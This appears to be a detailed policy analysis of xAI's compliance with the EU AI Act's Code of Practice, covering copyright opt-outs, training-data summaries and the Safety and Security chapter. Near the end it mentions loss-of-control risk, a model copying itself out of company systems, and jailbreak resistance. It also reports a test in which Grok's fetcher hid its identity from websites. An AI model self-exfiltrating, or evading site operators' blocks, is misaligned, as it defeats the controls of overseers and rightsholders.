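EU law requires a rightsholder's consent for copying a protected work unless an exception applies. Training a model involves copying because the developer must first download the works. Developers rely on Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, an exception for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. According to *EU AI Act*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, most observers think the exception covers AI training. At that time, however, the Hamburg Regional Court was the only court in the EU that had ruled directly on how the exception applies, in a photographer's case against LAION, which compiles image datasets.

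Besides lawful access, the exception requires that the rightsholder has not expressly reserved, "in an appropriate manner", the right to mine the work. For works on the open web, a machine-readable notice (one that software can detect) qualifies. The exception therefore covers a lawfully accessed work unless the rightsholder opts out, in which case the developer needs a licence.

Copyright law is territorial, and its exceptions differ from country to country, but the AI Act's copyright duty applies wherever a model was trained. xAI therefore cannot avoid the duty on the ground that it trained Grok under American law. Clifford Chance says the official reason for this reach is to ensure a level playing field for developers based in Europe.

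The Act requires a provider to have a copyright policy and carry it out, so a provider without one is in breach even if nobody sues it. The duty does not require that the provider never infringe copyright, and a provider with a careful policy can still lose a lawsuit.

### How rightsholders opt out

The usual tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website operator lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, should not fetch. The operator can address all crawlers or name particular ones. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* points out that the file only gives guidance. A crawler that ignores it can still copy everything.

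In practice, site operators have to name the crawlers they want to block, because an instruction to all crawlers would also turn away search engines, which most sites need for visitors. An operator who objects only to AI training has to know what each AI company calls its crawler, and the crawler has to identify itself by that name. Each subdomain also needs its own file.

Even if a crawler obeys robots.txt, some rightsholders cannot use the file to reserve their rights, because the website's operator controls it and may not own the works on the site. A musician, for example, cannot edit a streaming platform's robots.txt. *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the user-rights association COMMUNIA, makes this objection for music and film in particular. One alternative is metadata, which a rightsholder can attach to a web address or embed in the work itself.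 Embedded metadata stays with the file when someone copies it.

Engineers are also trying to remove the need to name every crawler. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* describes a technical proposal of 30 October 2026 that defines one entry for refusing AI training by any company that honours it. The proposal is only a draft, and the entry would not stop anyone from fetching a page.

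### What the five measures add to the Act

xAI's charge of "over-reach" is fair only if the Copyright chapter demands more than the law does. The text of the chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gives a different answer for each measure.

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory describes its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it current, applies it to all its models in the EU and assigns responsibility for it to particular people. The Act already requires a policy, and a policy that nobody carries out would hardly meet that requirement. The single document and the assigned responsibilities are small additions. The chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but does not require it.

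Measure 1.2, on lawful crawling, bars a signatory's crawlers from getting around paywalls and similar technical barriers. This adds little, since the mining exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access. The crawlers must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. An EU web page is to link to the official lists of these sites.

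The Act does not mention piracy sites, so the chapter's rule on them is new. Excluding whole sites also excludes some material that is there legally, but a developer has little reason to be confident of lawful access on a pirate site, and the official lists spare it from having to judge each site itself.

**Measure 1.3**, on opt-outs, is the closest to the Act. A signatory must use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. It must also respect other machine-readable protocols if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if they are state-of-the-art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks that the EU facilitates.

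The measure is narrower than the law in two ways. The Directive lets rightsholders opt out in any appropriate manner, so an opt-out in an unusual format could be valid in court and still fall outside the signatory's commitment. The measure also covers only crawlers run by or for the signatory. Earlier drafts included checks on third-party datasets, but the drafters deleted them after criticism from all sides, according to COMMUNIA. As the chapter states, the law still protects the works in those datasets.

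Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes. The Act does not require this. COMMUNIA overlooked this commitment, which survives in the fourth paragraph of the measure, when it wrote that the final chapter had dropped all commitments to public disclosure.

**Measure 1.4** requires a signatory to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical steps to prevent its model from reproducing training data in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in its terms. Clifford Chance notes that the Act has no rules on what models produce. COMMUNIA recounts that the drafters began with rules for companies that build on a model and for output that merely resembles a protected work, replaced them with a rule about memorisation, and then dropped that rule because the term has no legal definition.

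There is still a legal argument for the measure. Article 53(1)(c) refers to EU copyright law as a whole and mentions opt-outs only "in particular". If a model reproduces a protected novel, the provider may have a copyright problem however the model was trained, and a policy that ignored this would be incomplete.

Under Measure 1.5, a signatory names an electronic contact point for rightsholders, accepts substantiated complaints that it has broken its commitments, and handles those complaints within a reasonable time. The Act contains no such procedure. Without one, rightsholders can still go to court or write to the AI Office, but both are slow ways to report that a crawler has missed an opt-out.

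### The dispute over "over-reach"

Developers can make a better case against signing the chapter than xAI did. The commitments on output and complaints have no clear counterpart in the Act. Measure 1.3 also commits signatories to protocols that do not exist yet. According to COMMUNIA, the chair insisted during the drafting that robots.txt was the only protocol the Code could require companies to follow, because it was the only international standard. The chair offered "best efforts" for the rest. Rightsholders and COMMUNIA both objected, and the final text is stricter. A company that could have accepted the third draft might reasonably have hesitated over the final one.

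Signing the Copyright chapter also gives no protection against copyright claims, and a signatory must check for itself that its practices comply with copyright law in each member state. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that signatories have to "acknowledge" certain features of EU copyright law, including that it rests on prior consent unless an exception applies. This is accurate, and the same passage acknowledges the text and data mining exception, but a company facing copyright claims may prefer not to sign such a statement.

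These additions may affect even a company that does not sign the chapter, because xAI could have to explain in a gap analysis why it lacks a complaints procedure that the Act does not require.

Rightsholders think the chapter asks too little. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that 38 organisations of creators and rightsholders said they were dissatisfied with the EU's whole package of measures, because they do not get enough information to exercise their rights. Their view is supported by the lack of any check on third-party datasets, which lets a developer get from a supplier works that its own crawler would have had to skip. *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from NEMO, a network of European museums, makes the more basic complaint that developers use cultural works without permission or payment. That complaint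 is about the Directive, which makes mining lawful by default, and no code of practice could have changed that.

COMMUNIA, which speaks for users, wanted more public information about opt-outs. It partly agreed with the developers on output, and opposed the early output rules because they would in effect have required filters, which it saw as a risk to fundamental rights.

The description "over-reach" is fair for the complaints procedure and arguable for the rules on output. It does not fit the rules on paywalls and opt-outs, which mostly spell out existing law and sometimes require less than it does.

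### What xAI has published

The main evidence is the training-content summary, whose template includes a question about opt-outs. xAI has published two versions for Grok 4.5 and its successor. The July version is xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), and the August version, under the company's new name, is SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The table compares both versions, and what xAI has published elsewhere, with the Copyright chapter.

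| Measure | Summary of 8 July | Summary of 12 August | Other xAI documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Nothing | Nothing | No published copyright policy found |
| 1.2 Lawful crawling | Crawls "publicly available" pages | Adds a US piracy list as "a signal" | Nothing found |
| 1.3 Opt-outs | Respects "opt-out signals"; only example is X users | Adds instructions on crawled web content | Settings for Grok users |
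| 1.4 Infringing output | Nothing | Nothing | Consumer terms of April 2026 forbid copyright violations |
| 1.5 Complaints | Postal address | Postal address | Contact for infringing material on the service |

Searches under the names xAI and SpaceXAI turned up no copyright policy for the AI Act. They could have missed a document published under a newer name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, which the company uses in its October 2026 consumer terms (SpaceXSI, *Terms of Service*, 2026). xAI may also have a full internal policy, so the searches are weak evidence about compliance, but outsiders are left with only scattered statements to judge.

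The July summary does not mention piracy sites. In August, xAI wrote that it uses the US Trade Representative's list of "Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy" as a signal when deciding whether to exclude data from certain sites. It said these sites "have been recognized as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright". This is almost the wording of Measure 1.2 of the Copyright chapter, so xAI seems to have had the chapter in mind while declining to sign it.

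The practice is still weaker than the measure in two respects. An American trade official compiles the list, so it might omit a site that a French or Danish court has ruled against. And a signal is only one factor in a decision, whereas a signatory must exclude every site that meets the test. On paywalls, xAI has published only the phrase "publicly available", which suggests that its crawler stays outside them but does not confirm it.

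**Opt-outs.** In July, xAI's whole answer was that it respects opt-out signals and, as an example, does not train on the X data of users who have opted out. This is a poor example of the duty in the Act because the setting only helps people keep their own X posts out of training. It does nothing for a newspaper or photographer whose work is on another website or was posted on X by someone else. The setting was also easy to miss. When TechSpot explained the procedure, the box that allowed training was already ticked, and users could not untick it in the mobile app, only on the website.

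The August answer is an improvement because it covers the open web. xAI wrote that it respects instructions not to use crawled content to train its models. But the template calls for the "opt-out protocols and solutions" that the provider honours, and xAI does not mention robots.txt, metadata or any other method or standard. It also leaves out what its data suppliers do, although the template calls for this too and xAI obtained some of its datasets from third parties.

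xAI's sentence also does not show whether the company filters out opted-out works before or after copying them. The sentence is about whether xAI uses content for training after crawling it, whereas a crawler that follows robots.txt does not fetch disallowed pages at all. If xAI copies pages first and filters them later, it may already have copied works whose owners had opted out, and the mining exception would not cover those copies.

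### Can a website refuse xAI's crawler?

OpenAI, which signed the Copyright chapter, says on its crawler page that a site can keep its content out of training by blocking GPTBot in robots.txt. A separate entry controls whether the site appears in ChatGPT's search features. xAI's August sentence closely resembles OpenAI's explanation of GPTBot, but it does not give a name that a website can block.

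The summaries call the crawler "xAI Web Crawler" but don't specify whether that name works in robots.txt. TheStackFox's *Grok Bot User Agent* (2026) reports that xAI has documented three other names and links one of them, xAI-Grok, to training. Centinel Analytica's *GrokBot* treats GrokBot, another of the three, as the training crawler. Both come from companies that sell bot detection, so neither is a strong source, but if specialists disagree about the name, an ordinary site operator can hardly be expected to know it. Stanford CRFM's 2025 index gave xAI no point for disclosing its crawler's name and opt-out protocol. xAI has since supplied a name, which may not work in robots.txt, but no protocol.

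A more serious allegation is that xAI's crawler does not identify itself at all. Romm and Hufnagel, writing on behalf of Cloudflare in *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, say this makes it "impossible for website operators to block it". Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the web, so it is in a good position to observe crawlers, but it also sells tools for controlling them, and the article gives no data for the claim. Romm and Hufnagel also criticise Anthropic, which signed the whole Code, for publishing its crawler's name without a way to verify it, so signing the Copyright chapter does not guarantee good practice.

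TheStackFox published a test in which it asked Grok, on 6 February 2026, to fetch material from a news site and watched the site's traffic. The site received thirty requests in about a second from two data-centre addresses. All of the requests appeared to come from an ordinary Chrome browser, and none mentioned Grok or xAI.

The test does not settle the question about training. Grok was fetching pages to answer a user, and the crawler that gathers training data may be a different program that behaves differently. TheStackFox says it has never seen any of the documented names in its logs, which could mean that the training crawler hides its identity or that it rarely visits the sites in the sample. The test is also older than both summaries, and xAI may have changed its practice since.

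If the training crawler behaves this way, the August statement would be worth very little. No visitor would identify itself by the name in a robots.txt entry for xAI, so the entry would work only if xAI chose to read and obey it anyway. The AI Office could find out by asking for the crawler's logs and the list of protocols it checks. Website operators could also test the crawler if xAI published its name and IP addresses.

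### Output and complaints

Users of Grok agree to rules on copyright, at least in general terms. The April version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbids users from violating copyright law. The October version replaces the list of examples in the April version with a ban on illegal activity and a reference to the acceptable use policy. These consumer terms resemble the contractual half of Measure 1.4, but businesses that build on Grok have a separate contract.

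Evidence of the technical half is harder to find. Neither summary describes a safeguard against reproducing protected works, though the template does not require one. xAI (2025) says in its consumer FAQ that a trained model "does not reference or access the pre-training data". This is true in that Grok does not look anything up in its training files, but a model can still reproduce passages it memorised during training. xAI's terms also make users responsible for ensuring that Grok's output breaks no law. This may settle responsibility between xAI and its users, but it does not prevent the model from reproducing protected text.

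The April terms name a copyright agent and give an email address for complaints. The procedure is for rightsholders who find their work "accessible via the Service", and they have to describe where on the service it is. A rightsholder complaining that xAI's crawler ignored an opt-out has no such location to give. X's *Copyright policy* sets up a similar procedure, under American law, for material on the social network. Neither procedure covers complaints about training, and no other xAI contact for them was found. The consumer answers from 2025 explain how Grok users can keep their conversations out of training, but they were not written for website owners and offer them nothing.

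OpenAI's *EU AI Act* links to a form through which rightsholders can complain about the company's compliance with the Copyright chapter. xAI has no commitments under that chapter, and the Act does not require a form. But a contact for rightsholders would be one of the easiest ways for xAI to show that its own approach works, since people could use it to report opt-outs that xAI had missed.

### The "No" in the summary

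In both summaries, xAI ticked "No" in response to the template's question of whether the provider is a signatory to the Code "that includes commitments to respect reservations of rights". This answer is easy to misread. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, took it to mean that xAI had not signed the Code at all, and described xAI as the first provider in his collection to publish a summary without signing.

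xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter. The confusion comes partly from the form, which treats the Code as a single document that a company either signs or does not. Read literally, the question has no good answer for xAI, because the chapter it signed contains no commitments on opt-outs. "No" is more accurate, since the question is about opt-outs and "Yes" would have implied that xAI had accepted Measure 1.3.

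The answer also affects how much readers depend on the next box on the form, where the provider describes its measures. If a signatory ticks "Yes", readers can look up its commitments in the chapter, even if its description is vague. Because xAI ticked "No", its own description is the only public account of how it respects opt-outs, and in the August version that description is three sentences long.

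## The public summary of training data as a worked check

The training-content summary is the easiest of xAI's duties to check because the company must publish it on a fixed form. Outsiders can see which fields xAI filled in properly, but verifying the answers is harder because nobody outside xAI can compare them with the training data.

### What the template requires

The European Commission designed the template for people who may have rights over training data or an interest in it: rightsholders, people whose personal data a company collected, researchers, and businesses that build on the model. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, but the provider does not have to disclose individual works or the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

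The first part of the form identifies the provider, the model and its EU release date, and gives the size of the training data for text, images, audio and video. The provider ticks one of three size bands for each type of data. The text bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top band starts at 1 billion images, and at 1 million hours each for audio and video. For text, the provider may write in an approximate size instead.

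The second part covers six kinds of source, and the detail required varies:

- **Public datasets** that anyone can download free of charge. The provider must name and link the "large" ones, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public-dataset material for its type of content.
- **Private datasets from third parties.** For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider only says that it has licences and for what type of content. It lists other private datasets if they are publicly known and describes the rest.
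- **Crawled data.** The provider gives its crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period and the kinds of site, along with the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- **User data**, including which of the provider's services it came from.
- **Synthetic data**, the output of other AI models. The provider names those models if they are on the market.
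- **Other sources**, such as digitised books or examples that people wrote for the purpose.

In the third part, the provider explains how it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content. For illegal content, a general description is enough, for instance that the provider uses keyword lists or classifiers.

The Commission is not entirely consistent about domain names, but the much stronger reading is that providers must list them. In the form, it instructs providers to list names such as "example.com", and it suggests attaching the list as a file. It repeats the 10% rule in its FAQ. In its explanatory notice, however, it writes of a summary "in a summarised narrative form", which a provider might take as permission to describe the sites in general terms.

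Some campaigners think that even a perfectly completed template would reveal too little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the AI Office weakened the template by accepting broad ranges where Open Future had proposed precise figures.

The summary must be public by the day the model reaches the EU market. If the provider then trains the model on more data, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Several versions of a model may share a summary if the content would be identical, but the provider must name each version.

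### From no summary to three

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public training-data summaries from six prominent providers (xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral) and found none. They report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that a wider search found only five documents. One, for Microsoft's Phi-4, did not have the proper title, and they were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as a summary.

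xAI's first summary covers Grok 4.5. SpacexAI dated it 8 July 2026 and gave 14 July as the day the model reached the EU market. If xAI published the document on the date it bears, it was six days early. A summary for a speech model followed on 29 July, in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), and an updated version of the Grok 4.5 summary on 12 August. Both of these carry the same date as the EU release of the model they cover, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 and Grok 4.6 respectively.

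xAI compares well on timing with OpenAI, a full signatory. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, which probably explains the rush. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August.

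### The Grok models without a summary

xAI released several models between August 2025 and July 2026 for which no summary has come to light. Whether it owed one depends mostly on whether the model came from a new pre-training run, since models from the older runs have until August 2027.

| Model | Release | Summary | Was one due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | None found | Only if it came from a new run |
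| Grok 4.1 and 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | None found | Only if they came from a new run |
| Grok 4.20 and 4.3 | By July 2026 | None found | Only if they came from a new run |
| Grok Build 0.1, for coding | About June 2026 | None found | Unclear; origin and EU release unknown |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview, for video | June 2026 | None found | Unclear; may not be a general-purpose model |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 (EU) | 8 July | Yes |
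| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 29 July 2026 (EU) | 29 July | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 (EU) | 12 August | Yes, as an update |

The 2025 dates come from a copy of xAI's news page, and the dates for the coding and video models come from the release list in xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*. The video model's status is borderline because it turns images into video, whereas the Commission's rule of thumb mentions models that start from text.

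There is less doubt about Grok 4.5. In the form's "model dependencies" field, where a provider names any marketed model that it modified to make the new one, xAI wrote "Not applicable". xAI has therefore stated publicly that Grok 4.5 is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier Grok on the EU market. This nearly rules out the 2027 deadline, although Grok 4.5 could still share an unreleased base with an older model.

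Neither version of the Grok 4.5 summary mentions Grok 4.7, the successor to Grok 4.6. If xAI built Grok 4.7 on a new pre-training run and released it in the EU, a full summary was due on the day of release. If it is another fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, xAI could argue that the new data were too minor to justify an update before 12 February 2027, six months after the last one. Even then, the existing summary should name Grok 4.7 among the models it covers. xAI added Grok 4.6 to the summary on the day that model was released, so it knows what the Commission expects.

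The most systematic list of missing summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. As of 2 December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 46 models that, in the researchers' preliminary view, needed a summary but had none. Fourteen were Google's, six Anthropic's and four OpenAI's. None was xAI's, and the researchers did not explain whether they had judged the older Grok models exempt or had never examined them. Grok 4.7 was also absent from their lists of summaries found.

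A missing entry is weak evidence that no summary exists, because companies put these documents in odd places and the researchers found some by accident. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026, *Recommendations*) suggest that the AI Office host all summaries on one site, which would also let the public see which models have none.

### Grok 4.5, field by field

The table sets xAI's answers of July and August against the template. The August version covers Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 together.

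| Field | July version | Added in August | Compared with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Top band for text, images, audio and video | Nothing | Complete |
| Public datasets | Used; none named | General description of smaller ones | Names and links missing |
| Licensed data | Text and images | Nothing | Complete |
| Other private data | Used for all types of content | Mentions licensed images, creators' content and custom datasets | Partial |
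| Crawled data | January 2024 to June 2026; categories of site | Names X | Domain list missing |
| User data | From Grok and from other services | Nothing | Other services not named |
| Synthetic data | From its own models, "including Grok" | Names Grok 4.3 and gives purposes | Partial |
| Other sources | Data that xAI and third parties created | Mentions employees and tutors | Complete |
| Illegal content | Filters, keyword rules, classifiers | Nothing | Complete but general |

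xAI reports that its training data contains more than 10 trillion text tokens, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. This answer is complete but reveals very little. Maynard found six of 11 models in the top text band, including one with only three billion parameters, because the band has no upper limit. Providers can be more exact, as the image-generation company Bria was when it wrote precise figures into its form.

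Under public datasets, xAI should have named the large ones. Instead it wrote that the "primary source" of training was publicly available material from the internet, which does not answer the question. The 3% rule makes a blank list hard to justify. If no dataset exceeds 3% of the total, there must be at least 34, since 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. To have none to name, xAI would have to have used at least 34 public datasets for text, and as many again for each of images, audio and video.

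xAI can fill in this field when it chooses to. For its voice model it named four datasets: Common Voice, LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli and Fleurs. These are well-known collections of speech, and naming them gives away less than naming the sources of a leading text model might. That could explain the difference, but the template makes no exception for sensitive cases. The Commission's view is that it already balanced trade secrets against disclosure when it chose the fields.

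In July, xAI listed categories of crawled data such as patent databases, legal and government resources, document-sharing platforms and "region-specific portals". A newspaper publisher cannot tell from this list whether its site was crawled. The August wording is vaguer in saying that the main domains "may comprise" such a mix, but more specific in naming one site, X.

Other providers have the same gap. By 7 August, the Dublin researchers had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawls. Listing the top 10% of domains may be burdensome, since a crawler that had visited a million domains would have to list 100,000, but that is presumably why the Commission suggested a downloadable file. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. xAI offers no such service in either version, although the service,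 unlike the list, is voluntary.

**User data.** xAI ticked "Yes" for training on interactions with its model and "Yes" for data from its other services, but its description mentions only Grok. The other service is probably X, whose posts xAI reports elsewhere on the form as public content. The instructions partly allow this, because a dataset that fits two categories belongs only in the most relevant one. In the voice summary, however, xAI ticked "No" for other services, even though it lists X posts among the training text. The two documents don't make clear whether xAI treats X posts as user data.

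In the August version, xAI discloses its use of Cursor records only in the general description of text, not under user data, where somebody worried about their own code would look.

**Synthetic data.** The main addition to this field in August was the name Grok 4.3. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the same day that xAI had extended Grok 4.6's training with an AI-generated dataset meant to improve its reasoning. xAI should also have named Grok 4.5, which was on the EU market by then and, according to the model card, generated some of the training examples. The word "including" before Grok 4.3 keeps the answer from being false, but the answer is incomplete. xAI had named both models in the voice summary two weeks earlier.

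**Illegal content.** xAI says it uses filtering, keyword-based rules and classifiers, which are close to the examples in the Commission's instructions. The Dublin researchers objected on 7 August that xAI did not mention the removal of child sexual abuse material. Five days later, SpacexAI changed only the company's name in the passage. The criticism is fair because the instructions single out this material, so mentioning it would make the summary more useful. It is weaker as an accusation of non-compliance, because the field requires only a general description of measures.

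The August version also has a few clerical faults. Its title still refers only to Grok 4.5, it doesn't link to the July version, and it gives an EU release date only for Grok 4.6. Two of its more substantial additions, the statements about a piracy list and about opt-outs on the web, had already appeared in xAI's voice summary of 29 July, before the Commission's powers began.

### The grades from Dublin

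The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency (how well the provider gives the required information) and usefulness (how far readers can act on it). Its method breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether a provider gives contact details and whether those details lead to a specific contact point. Each answer earns no, half or full credit, which the researchers multiply by a weight from 1 to 25 based on how much they think the item matters. The grade depends on the percentage of available points. On the scale in *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), 95% earns an A+, 60% a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+.

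The table shows results from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, as of 2 December 2026. In the last two columns, the transparency score comes first.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets | Crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C (57) | C (51) | 7 / 0 | 62 / 39 |
| Grok Voice Think Fast (xAI) | C+ (71) | C (55) | 64 / 48 | 64 / 51 |
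| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ (66) | D+ (47) | 46 / 7 | 73 / 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C (57) | D+ (48) | 36 / 44 | 68 / 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ (60) | C (53) | 6 / 0 | 61 / 39 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C (53) | D+ (48) | 32 / 44 | 55 / 24 |
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ (97) | A+ (97) | 100 / 100 | 100 / not applicable |

A C means "marginal" on the Lab's scale, which describes such documentation as not transparent and useful, with some major limitations. Grok 4.5 ranks 45th of the 64 summaries in the table, and the voice model ranks 21st. Much of the gap comes from public datasets, where Grok 4.5 scored 7 and 0, which agrees with the field-by-field check.

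The grades need careful reading, for several reasons.

- The researchers chose the weights by judgement, which they acknowledge is subjective.
- They count optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward companies that volunteer more. A provider can therefore lose points without leaving out anything the law requires.
- They assume that answers are correct unless the document contradicts itself.
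- For the first five summaries, one person scored and another checked, and they recorded no disagreement. This is a weaker test than the independent double scoring behind Stanford's index.

Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. Grok 4.5 has a C for usefulness and Claude Opus 5 a D+, but only three points separate them. Some scores look generous. Grok 4.5 received full marks for user data, although xAI said it used data from other services and did not name them.

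The Lab's overview gives no version number for the Grok 4.5 summary that the Lab graded. If it graded the July version, the August additions might raise the score slightly, but they would not fill the two largest gaps, the names of public datasets and the list of domains.

### Signing the Code and the quality of summaries

The summaries from the full signatories in the table (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) scored much like those from xAI and Meta. For the five companies' flagship models, transparency ranges from 53 to 66 and usefulness from 47 to 53. The full signatories do a little better on transparency, where none scores below Grok 4.5 or Muse Spark. They have no such lead on usefulness, where Grok 4.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and Muse Spark ties with Claude Opus 5.

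Scores within one company can differ by more than this. xAI's two summaries are 14 points apart on transparency, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's flagship and Meta's. Microsoft, another full signatory, scored about 70 for several recent models and 32 for Phi-4, the lowest score of all. A company's one-time decision, such as whether to sign, cannot explain these differences.

The kind of data a developer uses seems to matter more. Most of the developers at the top of the table are small or non-profit, including Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. In Maynard's comparison, the Swiss group's Apertus model used only public datasets, and its developers said they had run no crawler. A developer like that has less to disclose and perhaps less to lose by disclosing it. The method also favours such developers because it leaves out questions about sources a provider did not use.

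There was no strong reason to expect signing to make much difference here, because no chapter of the Code covers the summary. With only one partial signatory, the grades cannot show what xAI would have published had it signed the other chapters. The grades cover only summaries that exist, so Google's 14 missing documents do not lower its scores. A provider could also get a high grade for a clear, consistent summary that misdescribed its data, because the researchers have no access to the data.

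## What the signed Safety and Security chapter requires of xAI

The chapter xAI signed sets out a process that begins while a model is in training and lasts as long as the model is on the market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides this process into ten commitments. The commitments apply to models rather than to the products that contain them, although a signatory has to consider how the surrounding software changes the risk.

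### Before a model reaches the market

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general rules for managing systemic risk. The framework must give the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the safeguards required at each level of risk, and the people responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

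The company then identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. It compiles its own list from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever is on that list, it must also assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
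- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, using techniques at least as good as those of the people who might misuse it, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier safe model or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified.

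For the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin, and may go ahead with the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. xAI must also protect the model's parameters from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems, and for a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

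### What xAI must disclose, and when

Although xAI refused to sign the Transparency chapter, it must still give the AI Office a Model Report on each model under the Safety and Security chapter. The report can be redacted only where national security law requires it. It describes the model's architecture, training method and data in general terms. It must include the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message), a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. On request, xAI must also supply a detailed description of the architecture.

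This overlaps with the documentation that the Transparency chapter covers. By not signing that chapter, xAI mainly avoided the commitments to its customers and the Code's format for reporting figures that the Act requires anyway, such as training time and energy use.

| Step | Deadline in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and two weeks before release |
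| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval |
| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release |
| Update the Model Report | Every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days after learning of the model's involvement |
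| Report a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days |
| Report a death | Ten days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Follow up on an incident | Every four weeks until it is resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that |

A company may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

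The chapter requires much less disclosure to the public than to the AI Office. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details. The public record on xAI could therefore be thin even if xAI gives the AI Office everything the chapter requires.

### Other methods, and time to catch up

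The chapter gives companies some room to use their own methods. According to its recitals, if a provider can show equal or better safety results by other, more efficient means, others should recognise this as an advance in the state of the art. This principle does not cancel any of the ten commitments, but the chapter's definition of an "appropriate" measure includes innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art, and the chapter explicitly allows alternative security measures that achieve the same objective. A company that relies on an innovative method must keep a justification for the AI Office. xAI could use this flexibility to defend an unusual test, but would struggle to justify not testing at all.

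xAI could also count on the European Commission's promise of good faith towards signatories that were still catching up. The Commission gave the cybersecurity commitment as an example of one that takes time. Its reason for the promise was that the Code was so new, which is a weaker excuse now that the first year is over.

A company can also do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It doesn't have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary. A model can serve as the reference without going through the full process if it was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. This may have helped xAI, which released Grok 4 on 9 July.

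xAI would still need to have no other reasonable grounds for thinking Grok 4's risks unacceptable. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the page on which Microsoft offers the model to its cloud customers, reports that the company's own tests found it "less aligned" than other models it offers, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. That is a reason for caution, although scoring below rivals does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. The exemption is also of little use for xAI's newest models. It is meant for models that score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.6 its most capable model to date.

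### The framework of August 2025

xAI published its framework three weeks after it announced that it would sign. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, deals with two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and sets one numerical limit for each.

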